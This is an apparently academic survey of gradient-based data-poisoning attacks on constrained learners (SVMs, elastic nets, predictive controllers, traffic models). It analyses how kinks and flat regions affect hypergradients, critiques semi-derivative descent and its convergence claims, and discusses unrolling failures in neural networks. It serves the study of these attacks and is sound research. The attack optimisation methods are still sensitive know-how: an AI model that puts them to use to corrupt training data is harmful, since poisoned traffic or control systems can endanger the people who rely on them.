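One objection is that a search should almost never land on a kink. *Double Momentum Method for Lower-Level Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (Shi, Chang and Gu) points out that the solution map is Lipschitz continuous if the learner's loss is strongly convex and smooth and its constraints don't depend on the data. The model then never moves by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the data. Such a function is differentiable almost everywhere, by Rademacher's theorem. The running example has one kink in a range six units long, and a random start has probability zero of hitting it.

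The objection is right about random starts, but it doesn't address flat stretches. These have width, and the derivative exists throughout them but is zero, so it gives the attacker no direction. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, note that a derivative that is very small but not zero can also make it hard for an attacker to find a useful change by gradient search.

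A search that starts away from a kink can still move to one, and the best attack may be there. In the SVM example, no piece has a maximum in its interior, so the maximum must be where two pieces meet, at $x = 1.37$. The slope is 2 on one side and about $-0.5$ on the other, so the gradient doesn't shrink as the search gets close, and a search with fixed steps hops back and forth. With a step size of 0.1, it overshoots by at most 0.2, which reduces the attack's damage by about 5%. Smaller steps would fix that. With many poison coordinates, the same hopping can be a bigger problem, because the search may use most of its steps crossing a ridge instead of moving along it.

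A gradient also describes the damage only on the piece where the attacker computes it. A hundred training points that can each be in one of three groups have $3^{100}$ conceivable arrangements. Most never occur, but a step of useful length can still cross several pieces. In the SVM example, extrapolating the gradient from $x = 0.6$ to $x = 1.6$ gives an increase in damage from 0.2 to 2.2, but the actual damage at $x = 1.6$ is about 1.63.

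Finally, kinks can cause errors in the derivative at nearby points, because training is never exact. At $x = 0.99$ in the constrained example, the trained weight is 0.0034 and the derivative is $-0.34$. A solver that rounds the weight to zero treats the constraint as active and returns a derivative of 0. Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2024), in *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation*, prove error bounds for both implicit differentiation and unrolling that include a term for this effect, which can grow without limit as the solution approaches a kink. For this reason, they leave open whether a full attack that uses these derivatives converges.

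On balance, kinks mostly slow a search down or blur its gradient, while flat stretches can stop it.

### Differentiating on the active set

The wrong formula has a standard correction. Write the active constraints as $g(x, w) = 0$, treat them as equations, and differentiate them together with the stationarity condition:

$$\begin{pmatrix} H & G^{\top} \\ G & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} dw/dx \\ du/dx \end{pmatrix} = -\begin{pmatrix} B \\ C \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \frac{\partial g}{\partial w}, \quad C = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}.$$

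$H$ and $B$ now include the second derivatives of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers. In the running example, the constraint is $-w \le 0$, so $G = -1$ and $C = 0$. The bottom row gives $dw/dx = 0$, as expected, and the top row gives $du/dx = 2$, which matches $u = 2(x-1)$.

*Bilevel Learning* lists four conditions for the gradient to exist. The loss and constraints must have second derivatives, the gradients of the active constraints must be linearly independent, the loss must curve upward in the directions the constraints leave free, and strict complementarity must hold. If only strict complementarity fails, a strongly convex learner still has a continuous solution map made of smooth pieces. The attacker also has to find the active set again after every step and solve a bigger linear system. Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues think this extra computation is probably why almost all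 gradient methods for bilevel learning avoid inner constraints.

*A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) avoids second derivatives. The method turns the active constraints into equations, adds a small multiple $\delta$ of the outer objective to the inner one, and solves the inner problem again. It then estimates the hypergradient from the shift in the solution. In the running example at $x = 0$, no constraint is active, the trained weight is 0.5, and the training loss has a slope of $2w = 1$ in the direction of $x$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the new weight is $1.1/2.1 \approx 0.524$ and the slope is 1.048. Dividing the change in slope by $\delta$ gives 0.476, compared with a true hypergradient of 0.5, and a smaller $\delta$ gives a closer estimate.

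The main guarantee still assumes that the inner problem is strongly convex, the constraint gradients are independent and the active set is correctly identified. For a smoothed version of the problem, the guarantee does not need the last assumption. Convexity is harder to drop. According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), the theory of constrained bi-level problems generally still requires the inner objective or the constraints to be convex, which excludes most neural networks.

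### Generalised Jacobians

At a kink, an attacker can use a set of derivatives called the Clarke Jacobian. It contains the limits of the derivatives at nearby points and everything between them. At $x = 1$ in the constrained example, it is the interval from $-1/3$ to 0.

Clarke Jacobians don't obey the chain rule, which both implicit differentiation and unrolling depend on. *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization* (Bolte, Le and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that contains the expression $r(-z) + z - r(z)$, where $r(z) = \max(0, z)$. This expression is zero for every $z$, but software that sets the slope of $r$ at zero to 0 and differentiates term by term gets a slope of 1 at $z = 0$.

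Conservative Jacobians are larger sets that do obey the chain rule. They may contain such spurious values, but only at a negligible set of points. Bolte and colleagues prove that the implicit formula works with them, provided every matrix that might have to be inverted is invertible. They also prove that if the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the search stays bounded, a gradient method using any member of the set converges to points where zero is in the Clarke set, for almost all starting points.

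The theorem justifies running ordinary differentiation software on learners with kinks, but it doesn't help with flat stretches. The set contains zero at every point on a flat stretch, so a search that stops there counts as converged. The LASSO search that stopped at $x = 0.5$ had converged in this sense.

The invertibility condition matters in practice. Bolte and colleagues built a small bi-level problem whose inner solution jumps from one corner of a box to another, and ran gradient descent on it with two standard software packages. With both, gradient descent cycled through points that weren't solutions, and small changes to the problem didn't stop the cycling. A jump is worse than a kink, though, and the solutions of strongly convex learners with fixed constraints don't jump.

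### Smoothing

The remaining option is to change the learner's problem so that its solution map has milder kinks or none. A barrier adds a term such as $-\tau\ln w$ to the training loss, which goes to infinity as $w$ approaches zero and so keeps the weight positive. A Moreau envelope lets the weight violate the constraint but adds a penalty, here $w^2/2\alpha$ when $w$ is negative. The table compares the resulting derivatives in the constrained example.

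| Method | $dw/dx$ at $x = 1$ | $dw/dx$ at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| True value | −0.33 on the left, 0 on the right | 0 |
| Unconstrained formula | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Active set | depends on whether the constraint counts as active | 0 |
| Barrier, $\tau = 0.06$ | −0.20 | −0.022 |
| Moreau envelope, $\alpha = 0.01$ | −0.33 on the left, −0.019 on the right | −0.017 |

Both kinds of smoothing turn the flat stretch into a gentle slope, which can help an attacker. Suppose a model-targeted attacker wants $w = 0.6$ and starts at $x = 2$. The true gradient there is zero, so gradient steps never move $x$, although $x = -0.23$ would hit the target exactly. With either kind of smoothing, gradient steps move $x$ left, toward that solution. But the slope exists only because smoothing alters the learner, so it disappears at $x = 2$ as $\tau$ or $\alpha$ shrinks and the smoothed learner approaches the real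 one.

Shi and colleagues use randomised smoothing instead. They write the learner's optimum in terms of a projection, which moves a point to the nearest one that satisfies the constraints, and average this projection over random shifts of size up to $\delta$. Their method does not require the solution map to be differentiable. However, the averaging only helps within about $\delta$ of a kink, and further into a flat stretch the derivative is still zero. The bound on the number of iterations also grows with the square of the number of model parameters.

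### A poisoned elastic net

*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* combines several of these remedies. Its inner problems are composite, meaning that each is the sum of a smooth convex part and a piecewise linear part. This form covers inequality constraints, the hinge loss and the LASSO penalty. A Moreau envelope smooths the piecewise linear part, and a small squared penalty makes the solution unique. As the table shows, a Moreau envelope can leave a kink, so the algorithm computes gradients at several random points near the current poison and picks a step that should improve the attack, judging by all of these gradients. It gradually reduces the smoothing and the sampling distance to zero. Under conditions on the limit point, the search ends at a stationary point of the original problem with an added penalty for exceeding the budget. This point need not be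 the best attack.

The poisoning experiment used synthetic regression data with 50 features and 100 training points. The learner was an elastic net, which combines the LASSO penalty with a squared penalty. The attacker could change every training response, but the sum of the squared changes could be at most about 3% of the sum of the squared responses. This allows a vector of changes up to about 17% as long as the response vector. The results are averages over five datasets.

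| Attack | Validation error | Test error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.48 | not reported | – |
| Random search, 2,000 tries | 11.3 | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| Gradient sampling, 101 points per step | 16.8 | 13.4 | 34.3 |
| Gradient sampling, 5 points per step | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.9 |

The gradient attack raised the validation error about three times as much as random search did. Part of the increase was specific to the validation data, since the error on fresh test data was lower. A second version removed the absolute values by rewriting the elastic net with twice as many variables. It reached 16.0 to 16.1 and took longer.

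Random search is a weak baseline when there are 100 responses to choose, and the experiment includes no plain hypergradient attack or earlier poisoning method, so it doesn't show how much the special treatment of kinks contributed. The sampling results suggest it may have contributed little. The theory requires sampling at least 101 points per step, but five did just as well, and the difference stayed under 3% for training sets of 50 to 250 points.

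The method can also stop at a poor solution. In the same paper's experiments on tuning the two penalty strengths of an elastic net, it often beat a simple grid search but sometimes ended up more than 20% worse.

### Poisoning a controller

Constraints are hard to avoid when the learner controls a machine, but Russo and Proutiere studied a controller whose settings come from an unconstrained inner problem, an ordinary least-squares fit to recorded data. The implicit formula therefore applies whenever the data determine the settings uniquely. Small, well-chosen changes to the data could make the controlled system unstable.

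In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) attacked a controller that does have constraints. The controller repeatedly plans a short trajectory from past measurements, with hard limits on its commands and predicted outputs. The plan takes the place of the trained model, and the attacker alters recent sensor readings to push the planned commands toward ones they choose.

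Yu and colleagues write the plan's optimality conditions as equations that contain a projection onto the limits, then differentiate these equations. They rely on the argument that the projection is differentiable almost everywhere, and use a pseudoinverse in case the matrix they need to invert is singular. The attack computes the derivative once, at the unaltered readings, and then chooses the best perturbation within the budget as if the response were linear. On a simulated quadrotor, the attack caused more than ten times as much tracking error as random perturbations did.

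One gradient was evidently enough to do a lot of damage in this case, despite any kinks. But the attack was compared only with random noise, so the result doesn't show how close it came to the worst possible attack. The linear approximation also treats a planned command as fixed when it is at its limit and the limit is strictly active, because its derivative there is zero. The attack therefore doesn't account for larger changes to the readings that might move the command off the limit.

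## Can one-sided derivatives take the gradient's place?

The solution map has no gradient at a kink, but it can still change at a definite rate in each direction. For a function $F$, a position $x$ and a direction $d$, that rate is the semi-derivative:

$$DF(x)(d) = \lim_{t \to 0^+} \frac{F(x+td) - F(x)}{t}.$$

Where a gradient exists, reversing the direction $d$ only flips the sign of the semi-derivative, and a single vector gives the semi-derivative in every direction. This fails at a kink. For example, $|x|$ rises at rate 1 in both directions from zero. In a May 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues built a poisoning attack that moves the data in the direction with the best semi-derivative instead of following a gradient.

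### The learner and the attacker

The victim is a traffic model whose parameters must satisfy equations or inequalities. Traffic data often come from the phones and vehicles of volunteers, so a malicious user can falsify a few records. The attacker knows the data and the model, edits existing points, and solves

$$\min_x \; F(x) = \|\hat w(x) - w^*\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - \bar x\| \le \delta, \quad x \in X.$$

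Here $x$ is the whole training set, $\bar x$ is its clean version, $w^*$ is the target model, and $X$ contains physical limits such as plausible speeds. A target is attainable if training on some allowed dataset produces it. Suya and colleagues had already proved convergence to attainable targets, but for convex learners without constraints.

### Computing a semi-derivative

The attacker needs to know how the trained parameters shift when the data move a little in direction $d$. Close to the current optimum, a quadratic can stand in for the loss and linear functions for the constraints. With $H$, $B$, $G$ and $C$ as in the previous section, the shift $s$ solves

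$$\min_s \; \tfrac12 s^{\top}Hs + (Bd)^{\top}s$$

subject to one condition for each active constraint $i$:

$$G_i s + C_i d = 0 \;\text{ if its multiplier is positive}, \qquad G_i s + C_i d \le 0 \;\text{ if its multiplier is zero}.$$

Equality constraints in the learner's problem stay equalities, and inactive constraints drop out. The inequalities are needed because an active constraint with a zero multiplier may become inactive, depending on $d$. The resulting problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle well.

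In the running example with the constraint $w \ge 0$, the kink is at $x = 1$, where $H = 6$, $B = 2$ and the multiplier is zero. If the poison moves right, the program minimises $3s^2 + 2s$ over $s \ge 0$, which gives $s = 0$. If it moves left, the program minimises $3s^2 - 2s$ over the same range, which gives $s = 1/3$. These are the correct one-sided rates. The table compares the kink with a point on each side of it.

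| Poison position $x$ | Constraint | Multiplier | Rate of $w$, moving right | Rate of $w$, moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | inactive | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 1 | active | 0 | 0 | +0.33 |
| 2 | active | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues take the underlying theorem from a textbook that one of them, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, co-wrote. The theorem requires a loss and constraints with continuous second derivatives, active constraints with linearly independent gradients, and upward curvature in every direction that the constraints with positive multipliers leave free. It does not require strict complementarity, so it covers kinks like the one at $x = 1$.

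Lipschitz continuity of the solution map does not by itself guarantee that semi-derivatives exist, although the paper describes it as the condition that does. For example, $x\sin(\ln|x|)$ is Lipschitz, but its average slope between 0 and $t$ is $\sin(\ln t)$, which keeps oscillating as $t$ shrinks, so it has no semi-derivative at 0. This doesn't affect the method, because the theorem's conditions guarantee both Lipschitz continuity and the existence of semi-derivatives.

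If no active constraint has a zero multiplier, the program has no inequalities left and reduces to the linear system for the active set from the previous section. The semi-derivative is then the ordinary gradient applied to $d$. The two methods can therefore give different answers only at a kink.

### Descent, and a toy problem

Since the distance to the target is smooth in the parameters, the chain rule gives

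$$DF(x)(d) = 2(\hat w - w^*)^{\top} D\hat w(x)(d).$$

At each step, the attacker picks the allowed direction of length one with the most negative $DF$, moves the data that way and retrains the model. The search stops when no allowed direction has a negative $DF$.

In the constrained example with the earlier target of $w^* = 0.6$, the point $x = 1$ is at the edge of the flat stretch. Moving left from there reduces $F$ at a rate of 0.4, and moving right leaves it unchanged. Semi-derivative descent therefore moves left and reaches the target at $x = -0.23$, whereas a gradient method that treated the constraint as active would compute a gradient of zero and stop. But one-sided derivatives help only at the edge. Inside the flat stretch, for example at $x = 1.01$, where the multiplier is 0.02, both semi-derivatives are zero and semi-derivative descent stops too.

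Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a small problem in which the attacker maximises $x + 2y$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. The learner picks the smallest $y$ that satisfies $y \ge x$ and $y \ge -x$, so $y = |x|$ and the objective is $x + 2|x|$. The clean data are at $x = 0$, where the objective has a kink. From there the objective rises at a rate of 3 to the right and 1 to the left. The method correctly moves right and ends at $x = 1$ with a value of 3.

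Starting from $x = -0.1$ gives a different result. The objective has an ordinary derivative of $-1$ there, so the method moves left, as gradient ascent would, and stops at $x = -1$ with a value of 1. The same happens from every starting point to the left of zero. The semi-derivative compares the two sides of a kink only when the current point is at the kink, so it doesn't detect a better slope a short distance away. Gradient sampling, the remedy in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, does use gradients from nearby points. Here, though, it would probably find gradients pointing in opposite directions, shrink its sampling distance until it sampled only the left side, and move left as well.

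An ordinary gradient program might move in the correct direction even at zero. Differentiation software commonly assigns $|x|$ a slope of 0 there, which makes the objective's computed slope 1, so the search moves right.

The toy problem also does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. At $x = 0$ both constraints are active, but the learner has only one variable, so the constraint gradients cannot be linearly independent. The multipliers are not unique either, and for any valid pair, the quadratic program has no solution in at least one of the two directions. The semi-derivatives exist and follow directly from the formula $|x|$, but the proposed procedure does not compute them.

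### The convergence theorem

Wang and colleagues prove that their method converges to any attainable target if $F$ meets two conditions. $F$ has to be strongly convex, with at least the curvature of $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\|x\|^2$. It also has to be twice directionally differentiable, with second derivatives no larger than $L$. The prescribed step length is $-DF/L$, and the distance from the optimal value then shrinks by a constant factor:

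$$F(x^k) - F(x^*) \le \left(1 - \frac{\sigma}{L}\right)^k \left(F(\bar x) - F(x^*)\right).$$

(The theorem as printed has the signs reversed, but the proof yields this version.)

The argument is the usual one for gradient descent. Each step lowers $F$ by at least $DF^2/2L$ because the curvature is bounded, and the remaining gap is at most $DF^2/2\sigma$ because $F$ is strongly convex. Each step therefore removes at least a fraction $\sigma/L$ of the gap. This works for smooth, strongly convex functions as long as the full step stays within the budget, but the proof does not show that it does.

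But $F$ is rarely convex. The paper's appendix remarks that using the squared distance satisfies the assumption. The squared distance is strongly convex in the *parameters*, but the attacker moves the *data*, and the solution map from data to parameters can give $F$ almost any shape as a function of the data. In the running example without a constraint, take $w^* = -0.183$, which the attacker could reach exactly by placing the poison at $x = 2.73$. Descent from $x = -1$ starts with $F = 0.72$, moves left because that lowers the fitted slope, and ends at the boundary $x = -3$ with $F = 0.30$.

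At $x = -3$ no allowed move reduces $F$. A corollary in the paper states that a point with no improving direction is a global minimum of any semi-differentiable function. But the proof uses convexity, and without that assumption the corollary would imply that the failed attack is optimal.

Strong convexity fails for SVMs for a more basic reason. Slightly moving a point that is well clear of the margin leaves $F$ unchanged, but a strongly convex function cannot be constant along any direction. The assumption therefore excludes nearly every SVM, yet the paper's only experiment attacks an SVM.

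The other assumption, that the semi-derivative changes at a finite rate, excludes kinks, where it jumps. For example, $F(x) = x^2 + |x|$ is strongly convex with $\sigma = 2$ and has a second derivative of 2 everywhere except at zero. According to the formula with $L = 2$, a single step should reach the minimum. But at $x = 0.1$ the slope is 1.2, so the step has length 0.6 and ends at $x = -0.5$, which raises $F$ from 0.11 to 0.75. The next step has length 1 and ends at $x = 0.5$, and the search then alternates between these two points forever.

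A larger $L$ makes the steps smaller. With $L = 20$ the search settles into a cycle between about $-0.026$ and $0.026$, which may be close enough in practice, but it doesn't converge. Steps that shrink over time would fix this one-dimensional case, but the proof would then need a different argument, because its guaranteed decrease at each step relies on a second derivative that doesn't exist here. As it stands, the theorem covers only functions without the kinks that motivated the method.

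### The cost of choosing a direction

Away from kinks, one linear solve gives the rate of change in every direction. At a kink, each direction needs its own quadratic program, because the rate along the sum of two directions is no longer the sum of their separate rates. If $k$ active constraints have zero multipliers, each may stay active or become inactive, which gives up to $2^k$ linear pieces. Finding the steepest direction is then itself a small bi-level problem, in which the outer level chooses the direction $d$ and the inner level solves a quadratic program.

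For the spam attack with about 15,000 coordinates, trying each coordinate in both directions would require solving about 30,000 quadratic programs per step. Even this search could miss a better direction that changes several coordinates together.

The published algorithm avoids most of the search by moving one training point at a time. It tries one random direction for each point, selects the point with the largest rate, and then looks for the best direction for that point alone. When a point has only two features, the possible directions form a circle, which is easy to search. The choice of point is noisy because a random direction may be almost perpendicular to the point's best direction, so an influential point can look harmless.

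The convergence theorem does not cover this algorithm, since it assumes the steepest direction over the whole dataset. Moving one point at a time can get stuck at a kink even when $F$ is strongly convex. Take

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 3|x_1 - x_2|$$

at the position $(1, 1)$. Lowering either coordinate by itself saves 2 per unit on its square but adds 3 through the absolute value. Raising it is worse. Lowering both together costs nothing extra and leads straight to the minimum at $(0, 0)$. A smooth function can't trap the search like this, because if no single coordinate can improve it, its whole gradient is zero.

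### The lane-change experiment

The experiment in the 2025 paper attacks an SVM that predicts whether a vehicle is about to change lanes. The data come from NGSIM US-101, a set of vehicle trajectories recorded every tenth of a second. The two features are the vehicle's sideways speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The clean classifier has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.93, with weights of $-7.64$ on sideways speed and $-13.34$ on distance. The attacker wants the two weights to be equal and so minimises $(w_1 - w_2)^2$. This is easier than forcing the classifier to match one particular model, because any pair of equal weights counts as success.

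Semi-derivative descent made the model's weights equal by slightly changing four data points, which visibly shifted the decision boundary. The gradient attack made slower progress and stopped after a few iterations. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of training points or the accuracy of the poisoned classifier, so the result shows that the attack can steer the model but not how much this harms its predictions.

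The comparison depends on how the baseline computed its gradients. The paper's conclusion attributes the baseline's poor performance to ignoring constraints. In *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction*, an earlier paper with fuller experiments on two other traffic models, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) state that the gradient methods ignore the learner's inequality constraints. Neither paper includes a baseline whose gradient is computed correctly on the active set, so neither isolates the benefit of one-sided derivatives.

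### Queue lengths

One model in the 2024 paper estimates the length of the queue at a traffic light. For each signal cycle, it fits a line to vehicles' arrival times and travel times, and the point where the line crosses zero indicates the queue length. The learner keeps the slope between two bounds because there is a limit to how fast a queue can clear. The attacker tries to move the estimated length as far as possible from the clean-data estimate while keeping vehicles in order and a minimum time apart.

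Wang and colleagues compared their attack, semi-derivative descent, with a classical gradient attack that chose the point to move at random and an improved one that chose the point with the largest gradient. The improved gradient attack matched semi-derivative descent until the slope reached its bound at the 13th iteration. Semi-derivative descent then continued more slowly, while the improved gradient attack began to undo its own damage around the 17th iteration and the classical one around the 21st.

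The baseline computed the gradient as if the fitted line could still tilt, even after its slope had reached the bound. Before the slope reaches the bound, the best attack tilts the line by pulling down points at the head of the queue and pushing up points at the tail. Afterward, pulling down a point at the head only shifts the whole line down, which is the wrong direction. Every point now affects the estimate equally, through the average height of the data, so the attacker should push all of them up.

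This is good evidence that an attacker should not ignore active constraints, but we learn little from it about kinks. After the slope hits its bound, the multiplier is normally positive and the correct derivative is an ordinary gradient, which could have been found by holding the slope fixed and differentiating the intercept. The paper's implementation compares one candidate direction for a free slope with another for a fixed slope and uses whichever has the larger effect. By the paper's own theorem, the free-slope formula no longer applies once the multiplier is positive, so the comparison is useful only at the kink.

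In simulation, the attack increased average delay at an intersection with adaptive signals by 8% under medium traffic and 15% under heavy traffic, with no change under light traffic. Three regression methods designed to resist outliers or poisoned data failed to correct the estimates.

On NGSIM data, semi-derivative descent again did better than the gradient attack. But the gradient attack never reached the slope bound in that run, so its gradients were correct throughout. The advantage must have come from something else, most likely the choice of which points to move.

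### Cars and trucks

The other model in the 2024 paper is an SVM that distinguishes cars from trucks by how much their acceleration and deceleration vary. Its weights were $-11.2$ and $-2.5$, and the attacker again wanted to make them equal. Semi-derivative descent succeeded by slightly moving six points, while the gradient attack slowed and stopped early.

Wang and colleagues traced the early stop to a moment when no training point with an intermediate multiplier was left on the edge of the margin. The baseline formula uses only those points, so it returned zero even though the true gradient of the weights was not zero. In the one-weight SVM of the previous section, for example, no point is on the edge when $x$ is between 0.5 and 1.37, but the weight still changes at a rate of $-2$.

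The theorem does not cover this moment either. This SVM has an intercept, and when no point is on the edge, a range of intercepts can be optimal, which violates the theorem's curvature condition. The weights are still unique, which is enough for an attacker who wants to equalise them.

The paper also plots the gradient and the semi-derivative at every training point, and the two differ for points on the edge. An SVM has kinks where a point on the edge has a multiplier of exactly zero or exactly the maximum. The paper notes that such points are rare and that real datasets often have none. Without them, the semi-derivative is a gradient, so a correct gradient would have matched it everywhere.

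The baseline formula apparently leaves out a term. When a point on the edge moves, the equation that keeps it on the edge changes too. In the one-weight SVM at $x = 2$, the poison point is on the edge and the weight is $-1/x$, so the weight changes at a rate of $1/4$. Ignoring the change in the point's own equation gives a rate of zero. Semi-derivative descent probably won this comparison because it handled the SVM's equations correctly, not because it could work without a gradient.

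In another comparison, Wang and colleagues adapted their method to add points and tested it against the attack by Suya and colleagues. Wang's method needed nine added points to reach the target, while Suya's needed only four. Anomaly detectors caught all four of Suya's points but none of Wang's nine, which had started as copies of real points near the margin.

### When training has many solutions

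The method assumes that the data determine a single trained model, at least locally. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail for neural networks and propose extending the analysis to sets of solutions. Wang, Wang and Ban, in *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, take a step in that direction. They replace the derivative of the solution map with a graphical derivative, which is the set of all parameter shifts $v$ that keep the slope of the loss at zero to first order:

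$$\{\, v : Hv + Bd = 0 \,\}.$$

If $H$ is invertible, the set contains only the usual implicit derivative, $-H^{-1}Bd$. If $H$ is singular, the set can contain a line or plane of shifts.

Their toy example is a network with two weights that predicts $y = w_1 w_2 x$ from the points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$. Any weights whose product is 2 fit perfectly, so the solutions form a curve. Suppose training has found $(1, 2)$, and an attacker shrinks both inputs by a fifth, to 0.8 and 1.6. A perfect fit now requires a product of 2.5. The Hessian at $(1, 2)$ is singular, so the implicit formula gives no answer. The graphical derivative gives the line $2v_1 + v_2 = 0.4$, so the product should rise by about 0.4. The true increase is 0.5, so the estimate is reasonably close for a linear approximation of a fairly large change.

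Wang and colleagues also prove a set-valued version of Lipschitz continuity for fully connected networks, assuming that the network has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly and that a matrix of second derivatives has full rank. They report accurate estimates of the new solutions for ResNet-56, a deep image classifier, when the training loss is close to zero.

An attacker would still have to choose a direction, and a set of possible shifts does not give the objective a single rate of change. This is harmless in the toy network if the attacker cares only about predictions, since all weights with the same product make the same predictions. But two larger networks that fit the training data equally well can make different predictions on new inputs, and so give the attacker different scores.

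## Why does the gradient mislead for neural networks?

A neural network's training loss has many minima, and the random initial weights and the order of the examples affect which one a run reaches. Each combination of starting weights and data order therefore has its own solution map, so there is no single map to differentiate. The victim will normally use a different combination from the attacker, so poison fitted to the attacker's run may have little effect on the victim's. Lu and colleagues noted in 2022 that indiscriminate attacks worked best on convex models, which fits the 2017 experiment where optimised poison barely affected a convolutional network.

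### One loss, two minima

One weight is enough to show the problem. Suppose the training loss is

$$\tfrac14(w^2-1)^2 - xw,$$

where $x$ is the poison and the attacker wants $w$ to be positive. At $x = 0$ there are two equally good minima, $w = -1$ and $w = 1$, with a hump between them at $w = 0$. Gradient descent with small steps goes to the minimum on its own side of the hump.

An attacker whose run starts at $0.5$ gets $w = 1$ and sees nothing left to do, but a victim whose run starts at $-0.5$ gets $w = -1$ from the same data. The implicit formula gives $dw/dx = 1/(3w^2-1)$, which is $1/2$ at both minima. This is the correct rate at which each minimum shifts with $x$, but it doesn't determine which minimum a run reaches.

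Some poison works on every run. Once $x$ exceeds about 0.385, the left minimum disappears, and at $x = 0.4$ every start leads to $w = 1.16$. The gradient at $x = 0$ doesn't predict this, since using it to extrapolate from the left minimum to $x = 0.4$ gives $w = -0.8$. Just before the left minimum disappears, its curvature approaches zero and the derivative of its position with respect to $x$ goes to infinity.

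In large networks, the Hessian is often singular because many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, as in the two-weight network of the previous section. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the Hessian can also be indefinite, meaning that the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others, because training tends to stop before it reaches a minimum.

Where the loss curves downward, the formula can give the wrong sign. Suppose training in the example stops at $w = 0.1$, still on the hump. The second derivative there is $-0.97$, so the formula gives $dw/dx = -1.03$, although a larger $x$ pushes the weight up at every training step. The usual fix, damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature before inverting it. With $\lambda = 2$ the estimate becomes $+0.97$, which has the right sign. But this damping also halves the estimate at $w = 1$, where the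 undamped formula was correct.

### Exploding derivatives

Unrolling doesn't need a minimum or an invertible Hessian, but it can fail badly in another way. Take the original running example at $x = 1$, where the trained weight is 0, and start training exactly there with a step size of 0.4 instead of 0.1. The slope is zero, so the weight never moves. The derivative of the trained weight should be $-1/3$, but unrolling gives this:

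| Training steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled derivative | −0.80 | 0.32 | −1.25 | 0.95 | −2.13 | 9.31 | 279 |

Each step multiplies the previous derivative by $1 - 0.4 \times 6 = -1.4$ and subtracts 0.8, so the error grows by 40% and changes sign at every step.

These derivatives are correct for this run. Gradient descent on this loss is stable only for step sizes below $1/3$, and the weight stays at zero only because it started exactly there. If the poison were at 1.001, the optimum would move by 0.0003, but after 50 steps the weight would be above 7,000.

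A smaller step solves the problem on a parabola, but a network's curvature varies, so a training run can pass through regions where small differences grow and still end at a good solution. Suppose the run in the two-minimum example starts at $w = 0.001$, with $x = 0$ and a step size of 0.1. The unrolled derivative climbs to several hundred as the weight leaves the hump, then falls back to the correct 0.5 as the weight settles at $w = 1$. An attacker who stopped unrolling near the peak would get a derivative hundreds of times too large.

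*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces such failures to chaos, in which tiny changes at the start lead to very different outcomes. The derivative after many steps contains a product of matrices, one for each step. If those matrices typically stretch some direction, the product grows exponentially.

Metz and colleagues ran one test that is close to the poisoner's problem. They trained a small network on handwritten digits using an optimiser with adjustable parameters, then differentiated the average training loss with respect to the optimiser's parameters. With few training steps, the loss was a smooth function of these parameters. With more steps, it was smooth in some places and extremely jagged in others, and at some settings the variance of the gradient grew exponentially. They chose the starting point and direction from ten candidates to highlight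 the instability, and many random directions were well behaved. The test therefore shows that the failure can happen but gives little indication of how often.

The same effect appeared when discs were packed into a box. When the discs started near a stable packing, as in an earlier study, their sizes could be tuned by differentiating through the packing procedure. But when they started at random positions, small changes led to quite different packings and the gradients became useless.

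*Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) attributes the gradient explosion in chaotic systems to the dynamics themselves, since it occurs even when the gradient is exact, so more accurate arithmetic would not help. In practice, researchers keep the unrolling short, which limits the explosion but brings back truncation bias. According to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), most methods that learn through unrolling use only tens of steps, while solving the inner problem from scratch may take 100,000 to over a million.

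### Differentiating only the last steps

An attacker can also train for the full number of steps and differentiate only the last few. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, show why this may help even when training converges without trouble. Early in training, unrolling evaluates its matrices at parameters that are still far from the solution, and the resulting errors carry forward. If every step shrinks the distance to the solution by at least a factor $\rho < 1$, they prove that the derivative's error after $k$ steps is at most

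$$\rho^k \dot e_0 + k\rho^{k-1}\,\Gamma e_0.$$

Here $e_0$ is the model's initial distance from the solution, $\dot e_0$ is the derivative's initial error, and $\Gamma$ measures how sensitive the matrices are to the parameters. The factor $k\rho^{k-1}$ can rise for many steps before it falls. With $\rho = 0.99$, it peaks after about 100 steps at 37 times its first value.

This happened on a small scale in the running example at $x = -1$, where the unrolled derivative had the wrong sign for the first three steps. If training starts at the optimum, with the same step size of 0.1, the first three estimates are 0.067, 0.093 and 0.104, which approach the true value of 0.111. Mehmood and colleagues recommend leaving out the early steps and warm-starting, which means beginning each inner run from the previous solution.

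Their theory assumes that each training step brings any two models closer together. This assumption fails in the running example with a step size of 0.4, and a network with several separate minima cannot satisfy it everywhere. Warm-starting also has a drawback for a poisoner, because the victim will probably start from fresh random weights.

*Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) measured how much weaker an attack is when part of the gradient is left out. The attacker adds fake users whose clicks should make the system recommend a chosen item to real users. Tang and colleagues found that earlier attacks left out the term for how the fake clicks change the trained model and kept only the clicks' direct effect on the predictions. In many recommender models, including the running example, that direct effect is zero.

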